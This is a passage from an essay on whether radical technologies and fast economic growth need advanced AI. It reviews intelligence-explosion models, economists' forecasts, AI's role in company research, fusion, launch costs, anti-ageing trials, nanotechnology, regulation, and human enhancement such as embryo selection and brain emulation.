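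Whether improvement accelerates depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than harder problems slow it down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with a fixed number of computers and human researchers. In this model, AI must quickly learn to do a larger share of research tasks while also quickly getting more work out of each unit of computing power. If AI's share of tasks doesn't grow fast enough, the tasks that only people can do hold up the rest. If its efficiency doesn't, the same computers are spread over more tasks and each task gets too little computing power.

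Progress accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the supply of AI research labour and the limit that human-only tasks set on research. Tadepalli estimates that it produces 3.45 doublings of the limit, well above the one doubling needed, and 1.07 doublings of the labour supply, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. The model assumes that experiments never run short of computing power, and a shortage would lower the chance of an explosion.

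Thorstad is therefore right that nobody can take an intelligence explosion for granted, but the evidence does not rule one out. Some projections of very fast progress, such as the cautious scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, don't depend on one.

### Slow adoption and the economists' forecasts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may become very capable but expect its effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to adopt them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Hospitals, courts and power grids have good reasons to test new systems slowly, and firms have to reorganise their work to benefit, as factories did with electric motors.

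How much this objection matters depends on how progress is measured. Slow adoption could hold down TFP growth for decades even if laboratories were making many discoveries. It slows research itself less, especially at AI companies, which can use their own systems as soon as they finish them. Davidson adds that only one country would have to remove the obstacles for growth there to take off.

Most economists seem to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and others between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the American economy first without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can review a scientific literature as well as a good PhD student and do half of the freelance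 programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI researchers finish projects in months or days that once took years, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance and the rapid one 14%.

| Median forecast, growth per year | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid AI | AI experts, overall | AI experts, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
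| GDP, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| GDP, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| TFP, five years to 2030 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| TFP, five years to 2050 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

The economists' overall forecasts average over scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Since they expect faster growth in the moderate and rapid scenarios, their forecasts imply that GDP would grow roughly 2.2% a year or less if progress is slow. Rapid progress would therefore add little more than one percentage point to annual growth.

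These figures are far below explosive growth. TFP growth of 2.5% a year raises technology 1.28-fold in a decade, compared with the 50-fold rise in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, although both assume AI that can do a researcher's job. Karger and colleagues found that the respondents disagreed about growth in 2050 mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, and much less because they expected it to arrive at different times. The economists most often attributed their caution to slow and uneven adoption, and many mentioned electricity and cars. Others pointed to ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

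In an earlier survey, every expert was at least 90% sure that growth in income per head would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Davidson discounted this partly because nobody had asked the experts to consider advanced AI. The economists in the new survey were asked to consider it in detail, and their median forecasts moved only slightly. This is real evidence against explosive growth, but it has limits. Only two of the 69 respondents were from the group of well-known economists whom the researchers tried to recruit. Respondents were also much less certain about the rapid scenario, in which the median economist gave a one in ten chance that GDP would grow more than 7% a year in the late 2040s. The precedents they relied on were also all technologies with which people still did the research.

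### AI's part in research in late 2026

AI already does a good deal of the work at the companies that develop it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Tadepalli, that length has doubled every four to seven months. But the tasks come from software and research, and METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than about 16 hours.

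Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September the company said Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Human staff supervised that work, and Anthropic cautions that its own models produced the ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and had to step in on more than half of the longer tasks the system completed successfully.

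None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Tadepalli points out that each developer reports a different statistic, and that nobody has shown which ones matter most. The weak-links formula offers a rough way to interpret them. With σ at 0.61, if AI could do 26% of research tasks by itself, in unlimited quantities, total research output would be at most about 2.2 times what people could produce alone. Claude's 26% is a looser measure because people were still involved, so the true gain from it is probably smaller. The limit rises steeply as AI takes on more tasks, to about 6 times at 50% and about 370 times at 90%.

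Evidence from AI companies may not apply to other fields, because programmers can check most of their work in minutes, while chemists and biologists often wait weeks for a result. Even within AI research, estimates of how fast software is becoming more efficient differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli calculates that settling that number would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, more than settling all his other inputs combined.

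## Which radical technologies could people develop without advanced AI?

According to the growth models, progress without advanced AI would be slow, but it can still lead to radical capabilities eventually. Whether it does depends on which technologies people can develop and what obstacles they face.

Bostrom (2009) proposed a "technological completion conjecture" in *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that unless research and development effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide within the limits of physical laws and available materials. The idea is that better instruments and theory from other fields keep making a neglected technology easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. People might also reach the same capability by another route. Funding decisions would then affect only when a capability arrives.

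Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but remain too difficult however long people try, or people might be able to build something and never do so. Research might also effectively cease without a ban if the number of researchers kept shrinking.

Even if the conjecture is true, it gives no dates. The table applies the earlier worked example (β = 2.4, λ = 3/4 and initial growth of 1.25% a year) to capabilities that require technology to reach some multiple of today's level. The figures are original calculations.

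| Technology needed | Researchers grow 4% a year | Researchers constant | Researchers fall 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 32 years | 55 years | 71 years |
| 2 times | 55 years | 143 years | never |
| 4 times | 111 years | 895 years | never |
| 10 times | 184 years | 8,300 years | never |

Average productivity is a crude guide to how difficult any one invention is, so the table only illustrates the range. But the conjecture is equally consistent with 184 years and 8,300 years.

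Predicting when a technology will arrive requires an estimate of how hard it is to develop. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that almost nobody makes such estimates, even in debates about what AI might invent. The closest work is exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to find a plausible way of building something long before anyone can build it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket got there. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes and that including failures might make the method look much worse. Even the successes showed only that a technology could work, without predicting when it would.

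### Abundant energy

Energy is not physically scarce. The world uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight. Splitting a kilogram of uranium-235 releases as much heat as burning roughly 3,000 tonnes of coal. But fossil fuels could not support a much richer world for long. Crawford calculates in *What if humans mastered every aspect of nature?* that the remaining coal, oil and gas would last 68 years if people used energy ten times as fast as they do now.

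Solar panels are already cheap, and they supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024. If solar farms average 10 watts per square metre, meeting all of today's energy use would take about two million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mexico. The remaining obstacles are mostly getting permission to build and the cost of storage and power lines.

Nuclear fission also works already. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria Among Over 50 Countries Eyeing Nuclear Power Development* (2026), the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* counts more than 420 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in operation and nearly 90 under construction, the most under construction in over 35 years. Thirty-eight countries have endorsed a pledge to triple capacity by 2050. Tripling today's capacity by then would mean adding about 35 gigawatts a year, not counting replacements for old plants. The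 capacity now under construction would cover less than three years of those additions.

Nobody has yet built a fusion machine that produces useful power. Physicists rate fusion machines by Q, the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy that heats the fuel. Only the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, has exceeded Q = 1, which it first did in 2022. Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects its SPARC machine to be next, for reasons that its employee Shankland (2026) explains in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*. SPARC uses new superconducting magnets to confine hot fuel in a ring, and the company designed it to exceed Q = 10. In July 2026 the chief executive said SPARC was about 80% complete but gave no completion date, according to POWER Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*.

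A power station needs a Q well above 1. Suppose half of the electricity used for heating reaches the fuel, and the plant turns 40% of its heat back into electricity. For each unit of heat that reaches the fuel, the plant uses 2 units of electricity and generates 0.4 × (Q + 1). It breaks even only at Q = 4, before counting the electricity for pumps and cooling. Engineers also have to show that a plant can breed its own tritium fuel and that its walls can survive years of neutron bombardment. Developing fusion power therefore still requires some new knowledge as well as capital.

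Fusion companies raised a record $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, according to *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (World Nuclear News, 2026). Banks (2026) reported in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* that about 70% of firms expect private fusion to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. But these firms depend on investors' confidence, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism. One of them, Helion, has said it will supply Microsoft by 2028, but Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that it was now hedging about when it would sell electricity.

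AI already helps with fusion. In 2022, Google DeepMind and Swiss physicists showed that a trained program could control the shape of the hot fuel in a working machine. Commonwealth is developing a detailed simulation of SPARC with Nvidia and Siemens. Commonwealth's chief executive says the simulation will do in weeks what would take years of manual experiments, according to POWER Magazine's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*. All of this is tool AI, so people could keep using it if only advanced AI were banned.

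### Cheap access to space

Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes about 9 kilowatt-hours of energy, or roughly a dollar's worth of electricity. Rockets need far more because they have to lift their own fuel. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the change in speed that a rocket can achieve:

Δv = v × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 3.5 kilometres per second, m₀/m₁ must be about 15, so a single-stage rocket would be 93% fuel at launch. But the fuel is fairly cheap, and launches were expensive largely because operators threw the rocket away each time.

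The cost of launching a kilogram into orbit stayed near $10,000 for decades. Crawford puts it at $2,600 for SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9 and $1,500 for its larger Falcon Heavy. SpaceX hopes to lower it eventually to $10 with Starship, which it wants to make fully reusable. If a passenger needs 200 kilograms for body, seat and supplies, the trip would cost $300,000 at $1,500 per kilogram and $2,000 at $10. Starship made 11 test flights by the end of 2025, but none put a customer's payload into orbit.

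The main constraint is a lack of capital, which stems from a lack of customers. Satellite internet pays for many launches today, but Crawford himself calls the economic case for space "sparse right now". He doubts that mining asteroids or collecting solar power in orbit will be profitable in the foreseeable future.

Engineers made rocket launches cheaper without advanced AI, which is good evidence for human-driven progress. The control software that lands Falcon boosters relies on conventional mathematics.

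### Slowing ageing

After early adulthood, a person's yearly risk of dying doubles about every eight years. A treatment that halved the risk at every age would therefore add only about eight years of life. To reach the 1,400-year average in Bostrom's simplest model, medicine would have to stop the risk from rising with age.

Evidence from animals suggests that the rate of ageing can change. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years. In 2009 American researchers reported that rapamycin, a drug given to transplant patients, lengthened the lives of mice that started taking it at an age comparable to 60 in people. Crawford cites a later experiment in which gene therapy partly reset the cells of old mice and extended their lives. No trial has yet shown that a treatment slows ageing in people.

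Such a trial would take years. Suppose a drug cuts death rates by a fifth, and researchers test it on 70-year-olds, about 2.5% of whom die each year. They would need to observe about 840 deaths to detect the effect reliably by standard statistical methods, which would take about 7,500 volunteers and five years. If each round of invention and testing takes a decade, a person with 40 years to live will see only four rounds.

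Better organisation can shorten some trials. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial took about three months to find that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives among severely ill COVID-19 patients. It enrolled thousands of people through ordinary hospitals with very little paperwork. But those patients recovered or died within weeks, whereas ageing takes decades. Researchers could instead measure a marker of ageing in the blood, much as they use cholesterol to test heart drugs, but they would first need a long trial to show that improving the marker lengthens life.

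Funding is a problem too. American researchers designed a trial called TAME to test whether metformin, an old diabetes drug, delays several diseases of ageing in about 3,000 people over six years. The trial was still short of money in 2025, about a decade after they proposed it. Metformin has no patent protection, so no company stands to profit much from testing it.

AI has sped up drug discovery more than drug testing. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and design a drug for a lung disease that mostly affects older people. In 2025, the company reported promising results from a trial with 71 patients, but larger trials still have to confirm them.

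### Molecular manufacturing

In the 1980s the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed building objects with molecule-sized machines that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right place to bond. Living cells support the basic idea, because they assemble proteins one unit at a time from genetic instructions. Drexler also made the bolder claim that artificial machines could build stiff materials such as diamond in a similar way, quickly and with very few errors.

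The chemist Richard Smalley objected that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to place single atoms and too sticky to release them. Drexler replied that his machines would not need fingers because they would guide reactive molecules into place, as enzymes do. That answers the objection but does not show that the machines would work well. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict their speed or error rate.

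A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a machine that placed a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to assemble that gram. Molecular manufacturing therefore requires vast numbers of machines working in parallel, and the only plausible way to get them is to have machines build more machines.

Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler, much less one that can copy itself, and researchers are nowhere near doing so. In 1989 IBM scientists spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which showed that people can position individual atoms. Crawford repeats an estimate that mature nanotechnology could rebuild every building, road and vehicle in the United States in a week. The estimate assumes the machines exist and doesn't address how hard they are to invent.

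Of the four candidates, molecular manufacturing is the most clearly held back by missing knowledge, and it may also benefit most from tool AI. Biochemists already use AI to design proteins that do not occur in nature, and Drexler originally proposed in 1981 to start with designed proteins and use them to build better machines. This route gives molecular engineers many new parts, but they cannot yet build a working manufacturing system from them.

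### Hope and its critics

A 2023 online essay for people worried about AI offered several of these technologies as reasons for hope in a world without AGI, along with genetic engineering, charter cities, prediction markets, and land value taxes. The author called many of the ideas speculative and did not claim that they would probably succeed. The essay's main argument was that progress on any of them would be worthwhile and that successes tend to build on each other. The author still thought humanity would need AGI eventually, but saw less reason to hurry towards it.

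Critics replied that these fields have been stuck for longer than most readers have left to live. People landed on the Moon more than 50 years ago, but a private citizen still cannot buy a ticket there. One critic expected the next 60 years to resemble the last 60, with more regulation and an older population. Falling launch costs show that a stalled field can recover, but the critics' point is that recovery can take decades.

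A second objection was that medicine is too complicated for people alone. Thousands of processes in an ageing body affect one another, and the critic argued that a doctor would die of old age before learning enough to control them, so extending life would take generations of trial and error. This overstates how much any individual has to understand. No one person knows how to build every part of an airliner, and research teams can likewise divide up a problem. Doctors also used aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it works. The objection is stronger if a successful treatment has to adjust many processes at once, because a change that helps one may harm another, and researchers cannot test every combination. Even then, one participant in the debate suggested, specialised AI might predict which combinations to try. Human trials would still take a long time, but they would slow down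 advanced AI as well.

The essay also asks why people who doubt fusion and life extension are often confident that developers can make superintelligence safe. That is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to build superintelligence quickly, but it doesn't bring the other technologies any closer.

### Are institutions the brake?

J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who has written on nanotechnology, argues in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* that regulation, not a lack of ideas, has held technology back. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, his explanation is that hostile attitudes led to excessive regulation, which kept nuclear power from spreading, so energy use stopped rising and growth slowed.

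In his Next Big Idea Club summary, *Where Is My Flying Car?*, Hall says that the energy available to each American grew 2% a year from George Washington's time to Jimmy Carter's. He named this trend after the historian Henry Adams. As Crawford explains it, Hall also sees that, of the technologies predicted in the 1950s and 1960s, those that needed little energy arrived, such as the internet, while those that needed a lot did not, such as a space economy.

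A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Elois Ate Your Flying Car* doubts that energy use per person followed a steady trend before it flattened. It seems to the commenter to have risen in steps, levelling off with wood, then coal, then oil. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because energy use per person flattened around the time of the 1973 oil shock, and slower growth would itself reduce demand for energy.

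France's record is hard to reconcile with Hall's argument. The country built a large fleet of reactors after the oil shock and now gets about two thirds of its electricity from them. Its productivity growth slowed anyway, perhaps because energy is a small share of the economy. Americans spend about 6% of GDP on energy, so halving its price would at first raise output by only about 4%. The long-run gain could be much larger if cheap energy led to new industries, as cheap computing did, but French electricity did not have that effect.

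Flying cars are a mixed case. Hall sees no technological or economic reason why people could not have them now, and his book persuaded Crawford, who had been sceptical. Seliger (2020), reviewing the book in *Where Is My Flying Car?*, replies that flying is difficult, uses a lot of energy and has catastrophic results when it goes wrong. China's regulator certified EHang's two-seat, pilotless electric aircraft in 2023, ahead of any Western equivalent, so rules clearly affect the timing. But regulation does not explain why that aircraft can stay up for only about 25 minutes.

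American reactors provide a better test, because the government recently changed the rules. An executive order of May 2025 set up a way for companies to test reactors with the Department of Energy's approval instead of a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The goal was for at least three reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) announced a fourth by that date. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), a blog post from November, counted seven new designs, though two came from a government research centre outside the pilot programmes. The first private reactor to reach criticality, from Antares Nuclear, did so less than ten months after the department chose the participants. The energy secretary said that no new privately developed American reactor of a comparable type had reached criticality in more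 than 40 years.

This is strong evidence that the old rules were delaying experiments, but much weaker evidence that new rules will bring cheap power. The reactors ran at almost no power, and Antares has dismantled its own to make room for a successor, which it plans to run for six months in 2027. The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026) notes that commercial plants still need the Commission's approval. Data centres have also made investors keener on nuclear power, so some companies might have built test reactors even under the old rules.

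#### Changing how science is funded

Other reformers want to change how researchers get money. Britain founded the Advanced Research and Invention Agency in 2023 with a budget of £800 million to back risky projects. In the United States, donors have set up focused research organisations, temporary teams that each build one tool or dataset too large for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a company. It is too early to judge either experiment's effect on technology, but older schemes offer some evidence.

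The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health. The institute funds people instead of projects, supports them for longer, and tolerates early failure. Its scientists produced nearly twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations as the comparison suggested they would have without its funding. The institute may have spotted promise that the economists' data did not show, so good selection could explain some of the difference.

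Sabrina Howell, another economist, studied small research grants from the Department of Energy by comparing firms just above and just below the cut-off. A first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. Firms on either side of the cut-off were otherwise much alike, so this is more convincing evidence that the grants caused the difference. Results for ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy research, were less encouraging. Anna Goldstein and colleagues found in 2020 that start-ups it supported obtained about twice as many patents as comparable firms but had no clear business advantage.

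Better funding could therefore meaningfully raise individual researchers' output. But in the earlier growth model, even doubling every researcher's output would put technology only about 17 years ahead of where it would otherwise be, about the same gain as doubling the number of researchers.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Past predictions of this kind of future have a poor record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to a baffling mistake.

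The panel rated about 45 of the 100 forecasts as accurate. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the best and worst forecasts. The best included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

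Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90–95% of such estimates. They separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply probabilities of up to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they put the first 100 above 83%, which would make them extremely overconfident. He adds that nobody asked other experts to make the same forecasts in 1967, so it is hard to know how difficult the task was.

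Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, so the average in other fields must have been below 45%. The economist Kay (1998) similarly argued in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone in 1966 who extended past trends in transport, materials and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. This pattern partly supports Hall, but a lack of energy does not easily explain the disappointing progress in medicines. A more likely common factor is that trial and error takes much longer with reactors and drugs than with software. All four technologies considered here are mainly in the slow group, which is a reason to add decades to their developers' schedules.

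Albright's scores are weaker evidence against the completion conjecture than against the forecasters. The scale had a separate category for predictions that had not happened yet but still might, and it counted a late success as a miss. Kahn and Wiener could have correctly predicted what people would eventually build but misjudged the timing.

Earlier forecasters did about as badly. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions it checked, all made by Americans, had come true or were coming true. Experts did little better than anyone else, and people were worse at predicting a technology's effects than the technology itself. But predictions of no change were about as unreliable as predictions of change, and critics who expect the next 60 years to look like the last 60 are predicting no change.

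## Could human researchers be made more capable?

Enhancement would make researchers themselves more capable, whereas the remedies considered so far would add researchers or improve their tools and funding. Research effort could therefore grow even if the population did not, which makes enhancement the main proposed substitute for AI. Bostrom gave the example of a cheap, safe drug that improved mental performance by 1%. Hardly anyone who took it would notice the effect, but if ten million scientists took it, science would speed up about as much as if the world had gained 100,000 scientists.

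A single improvement in researchers' abilities would raise growth only temporarily, but people might be able to enhance each new generation further than the last. If each generation of researchers, 30 years apart, achieved twice as much as the one before, research effort would grow 2.3% a year without any increase in the number of researchers. In the earlier worked example, that would sustain technology growth of about 0.7% a year, a little over half of today's rate.

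Yudkowsky and Soares, the best-known advocates of enhancing human intelligence, want it to follow a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might recognise their own mistakes well enough to design a safe superintelligence. They expect the work to take such people years or decades, and say that enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they add that having many more very clever people would also speed up science and medicine, which would weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI. Speeding up research in general would take far more exceptional people than solving one theoretical problem, for which a few dozen might be enough.

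Smarter people might also build advanced AI sooner. Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this worry in *New Paper* (2013) and could not say whether large gains in intelligence would make AI safer or more dangerous. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) replies with a "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks humanity would be safer if people were less intelligent, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were ideal, so more intelligence probably helps. The test exposes status quo bias well, but it does not show how large the benefit would be.

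### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from, and some companies now rank them by predicted intelligence using a polygenic score. Researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people to estimate the small effect of each of many thousands of genetic variants. An embryo's score is the sum of the effects of the variants it carries.

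Choosing the embryo with the highest score raises expected IQ by

gain = 15 × r × k / √2

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in points, and r measures how well the score predicts differences between siblings. The factor k is how many standard deviations the best embryo's score lies above the average. It rises from 0.56 for two embryos to 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each extra embryo soon adds little. The √2 is there because genetic variance among siblings is half that among unrelated people.

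Accuracy among siblings matters because a genetic score's accuracy among unrelated people can partly reflect differences in upbringing. Children who inherit variants associated with long schooling often also grow up in homes that encourage it. According to an article from UC Davis, the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings.

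The best-validated polygenic score for intelligence comes from Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. Herasight tested the score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings and 736 American pairs in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*. After a correction for the unreliability of short intelligence tests, the correlation between the score and intelligence was 0.448. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos is therefore 15 × 0.448 × 1.54 / √2, or 7.3 IQ points. The table applies the same formula to other scores.

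| Score | r | Best of 10 embryos | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly available score, early 2020s | 0.22 | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| Herasight, British siblings, uncorrected | 0.355 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Herasight, corrected | 0.448 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Ideal score assumed in 2014 | 0.71 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The last row comes from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that geneticists would learn to read most of the inherited part of intelligence from DNA. Even so, they expected embryo selection by itself to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years, with larger effects if families repeated it over several generations.

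Critics and enthusiasts of embryo selection estimate similar gains in IQ. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, calculates a gain of 6 points from ten embryos and notes that one person's results typically differ by 8 points between two tests a month apart. *How to Make Superbabies*, which is enthusiastic, also gives about 6 points. The sceptical essay treats its figure as an upper limit. Data on rare variants and more reliable intelligence tests would raise that limit, but probably not by much. If a genetic score could explain 40% of the variation in intelligence, about the most that recent whole-genome studies suggest is possible, selecting from ten embryos would yield 10 points.

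Actual gains will probably be smaller. Many patients never have ten healthy embryos, and some embryos do not lead to a birth. *PEStimate*, which presents a calculator for disease screening, found that earlier estimates of the benefits of screening were too high because they ignored failed implantations. If each embryo has an even chance of leading to a birth, the 7.3 points fall to a little over 5. Siblings also differ for many reasons that no embryo score captures, so the selected child would still score below a randomly chosen sibling about a third of the time. Herasight has not published its full method, so outsiders cannot reproduce its embryo score. The first children selected this way are too young to show whether the predictions are right.

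### Several generations in the laboratory

Iterated embryo selection would select embryos over several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. Scientists would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine those to make new embryos, and choose again. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might raise IQ by up to 65 points with an ideal score. With Herasight's score, the limit would be about 37, and the actual gain would be lower because each round uses up some of the useful genetic variation. Predictions would also become less reliable as embryos differed more from the people in the original data.

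The main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers have bred healthy mice this way, although few of the embryos survived. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs from skin cells by a different method, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. Even then, one healthy child born after one round of selection would be little evidence that five rounds are safe.

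Germline editing changes DNA in an embryo, or in the cells that become eggs and sperm, so that descendants inherit the change. It could introduce useful variants that neither parent has. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants, and even the most influential common ones seem to raise IQ by about half a point or less. If a typical edit added 0.2 points, 100 successful edits would add 20, assuming that the effects add up and that geneticists know which variants cause them. Usually they know only which stretch of DNA contains the cause. Editing can also do serious harm. Researchers at Columbia University reported in 2020 that cutting an embryo's DNA with CRISPR, the standard editing tool, often destroyed part or all of a chromosome.

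The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and was imprisoned for creating them. A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules banned starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. In the United States, Congress bars the drug regulator from considering applications to do so. Choosing among unedited embryos is less restricted. American clinics may select for any trait, though British clinics may not use polygenic scores. Michigan Public (2026) reports that some futurists imagine combining screening with editing, artificial wombs and laboratory-made eggs and sperm in a "Gattaca Stack", named after the 1997 film about a genetically divided society.

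### Implants and drugs for adults

Anything done to an embryo takes about 25 years to affect research, because the child has to grow up and finish training. Adults could benefit much sooner, but the available methods do little for healthy adults.

A brain–computer interface records brain activity through electrodes, and software translates it into words or cursor movements. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reported that an implant had let a man with motor neurone disease communicate at about 32 words a minute with 97% accuracy. A Stanford team had reached 62 words a minute a year earlier, though with many more errors. People normally talk at about 150 words a minute. Paralysed volunteers with implants from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, can use a computer by thinking about moving.

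Each of these implants restores a lost connection between the brain and the outside world. The implant in the Davis trial let a man say what he had already decided to say, but it did not help him think of something better. Healthy scientists can already type, talk and read faster than they can work out a proof, so a faster connection would help them only slightly. To improve reasoning, an implant would have to contribute to the reasoning itself, and nobody knows how to build one that does. Bostrom argued in 2014 that this might be as hard as building human-level AI.

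Memory implants come closer to enhancement. In 2018 American researchers stimulated epilepsy patients' brains with patterns recorded when the same patients had remembered something correctly, and their scores on memory tests improved by about a third. But many people with epilepsy have impaired memories, so a healthy person might gain less. Drugs have been disappointing. In a 2023 experiment, healthy volunteers who took stimulants such as methylphenidate worked harder on difficult puzzles but less effectively. A proposal from the same year to edit genes in adults' brains has since been called much too optimistic by one of its two proponents, because it would require breakthroughs both in editing and in delivering the editing tools to brain cells.

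### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular person's brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. This would not require understanding intelligence. A copy of a good scientist would also be a good scientist, and its owners could make more copies.

Scanning is the most advanced of the steps. In 2024 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Maps of a male fly's entire central nervous system and of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain followed in 2025. The mouse sample contained about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections, and its map took 1,600 terabytes of data. A human brain is more than a million times larger, so images of the same quality would fill about two billion terabytes. Correcting the tracing software's errors in the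 first fly map took an estimated 33 person-years. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million person-years. Better software could do most of that work, and tool AI already does much of the tracing.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how hormones and other chemicals change it. Biologists mapped all 302 neurons of a tiny worm in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces its full behaviour. The fly map has been more useful. Researchers combined it with a very simple model of each neuron and correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding and grooming. Reproducing a memory or a skill would be much harder than predicting a reflex.

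The computing power needed depends on how much detail matters. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that an emulation would need about 10^18 operations a second if it only had to track when neurons fire, and 10^22 if it also had to model electrical activity inside each cell. El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer of 2025, could run one emulated person at the lower level of detail. The higher level would need several thousand such machines.

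#### Hanson's economy of emulations

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson described an economy in which brain emulations do nearly all the work. Because copying a worker costs little, most would be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. Competition among copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware. Many emulations would think about a thousand times as fast as people, and the economy might double every month or so. Ordinary humans who had investments would live off them.

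His reasoning relies on the same loop as the economic case for AI workers, but starting that loop with emulations would take a lot of computing. At the lower estimate of the computing needed, emulating the 2.5 billion researchers required for a century of progress in a decade would take more than a billion supercomputers as powerful as El Capitan. AI could need far less because it does not have to copy how a brain works to match what the brain achieves.

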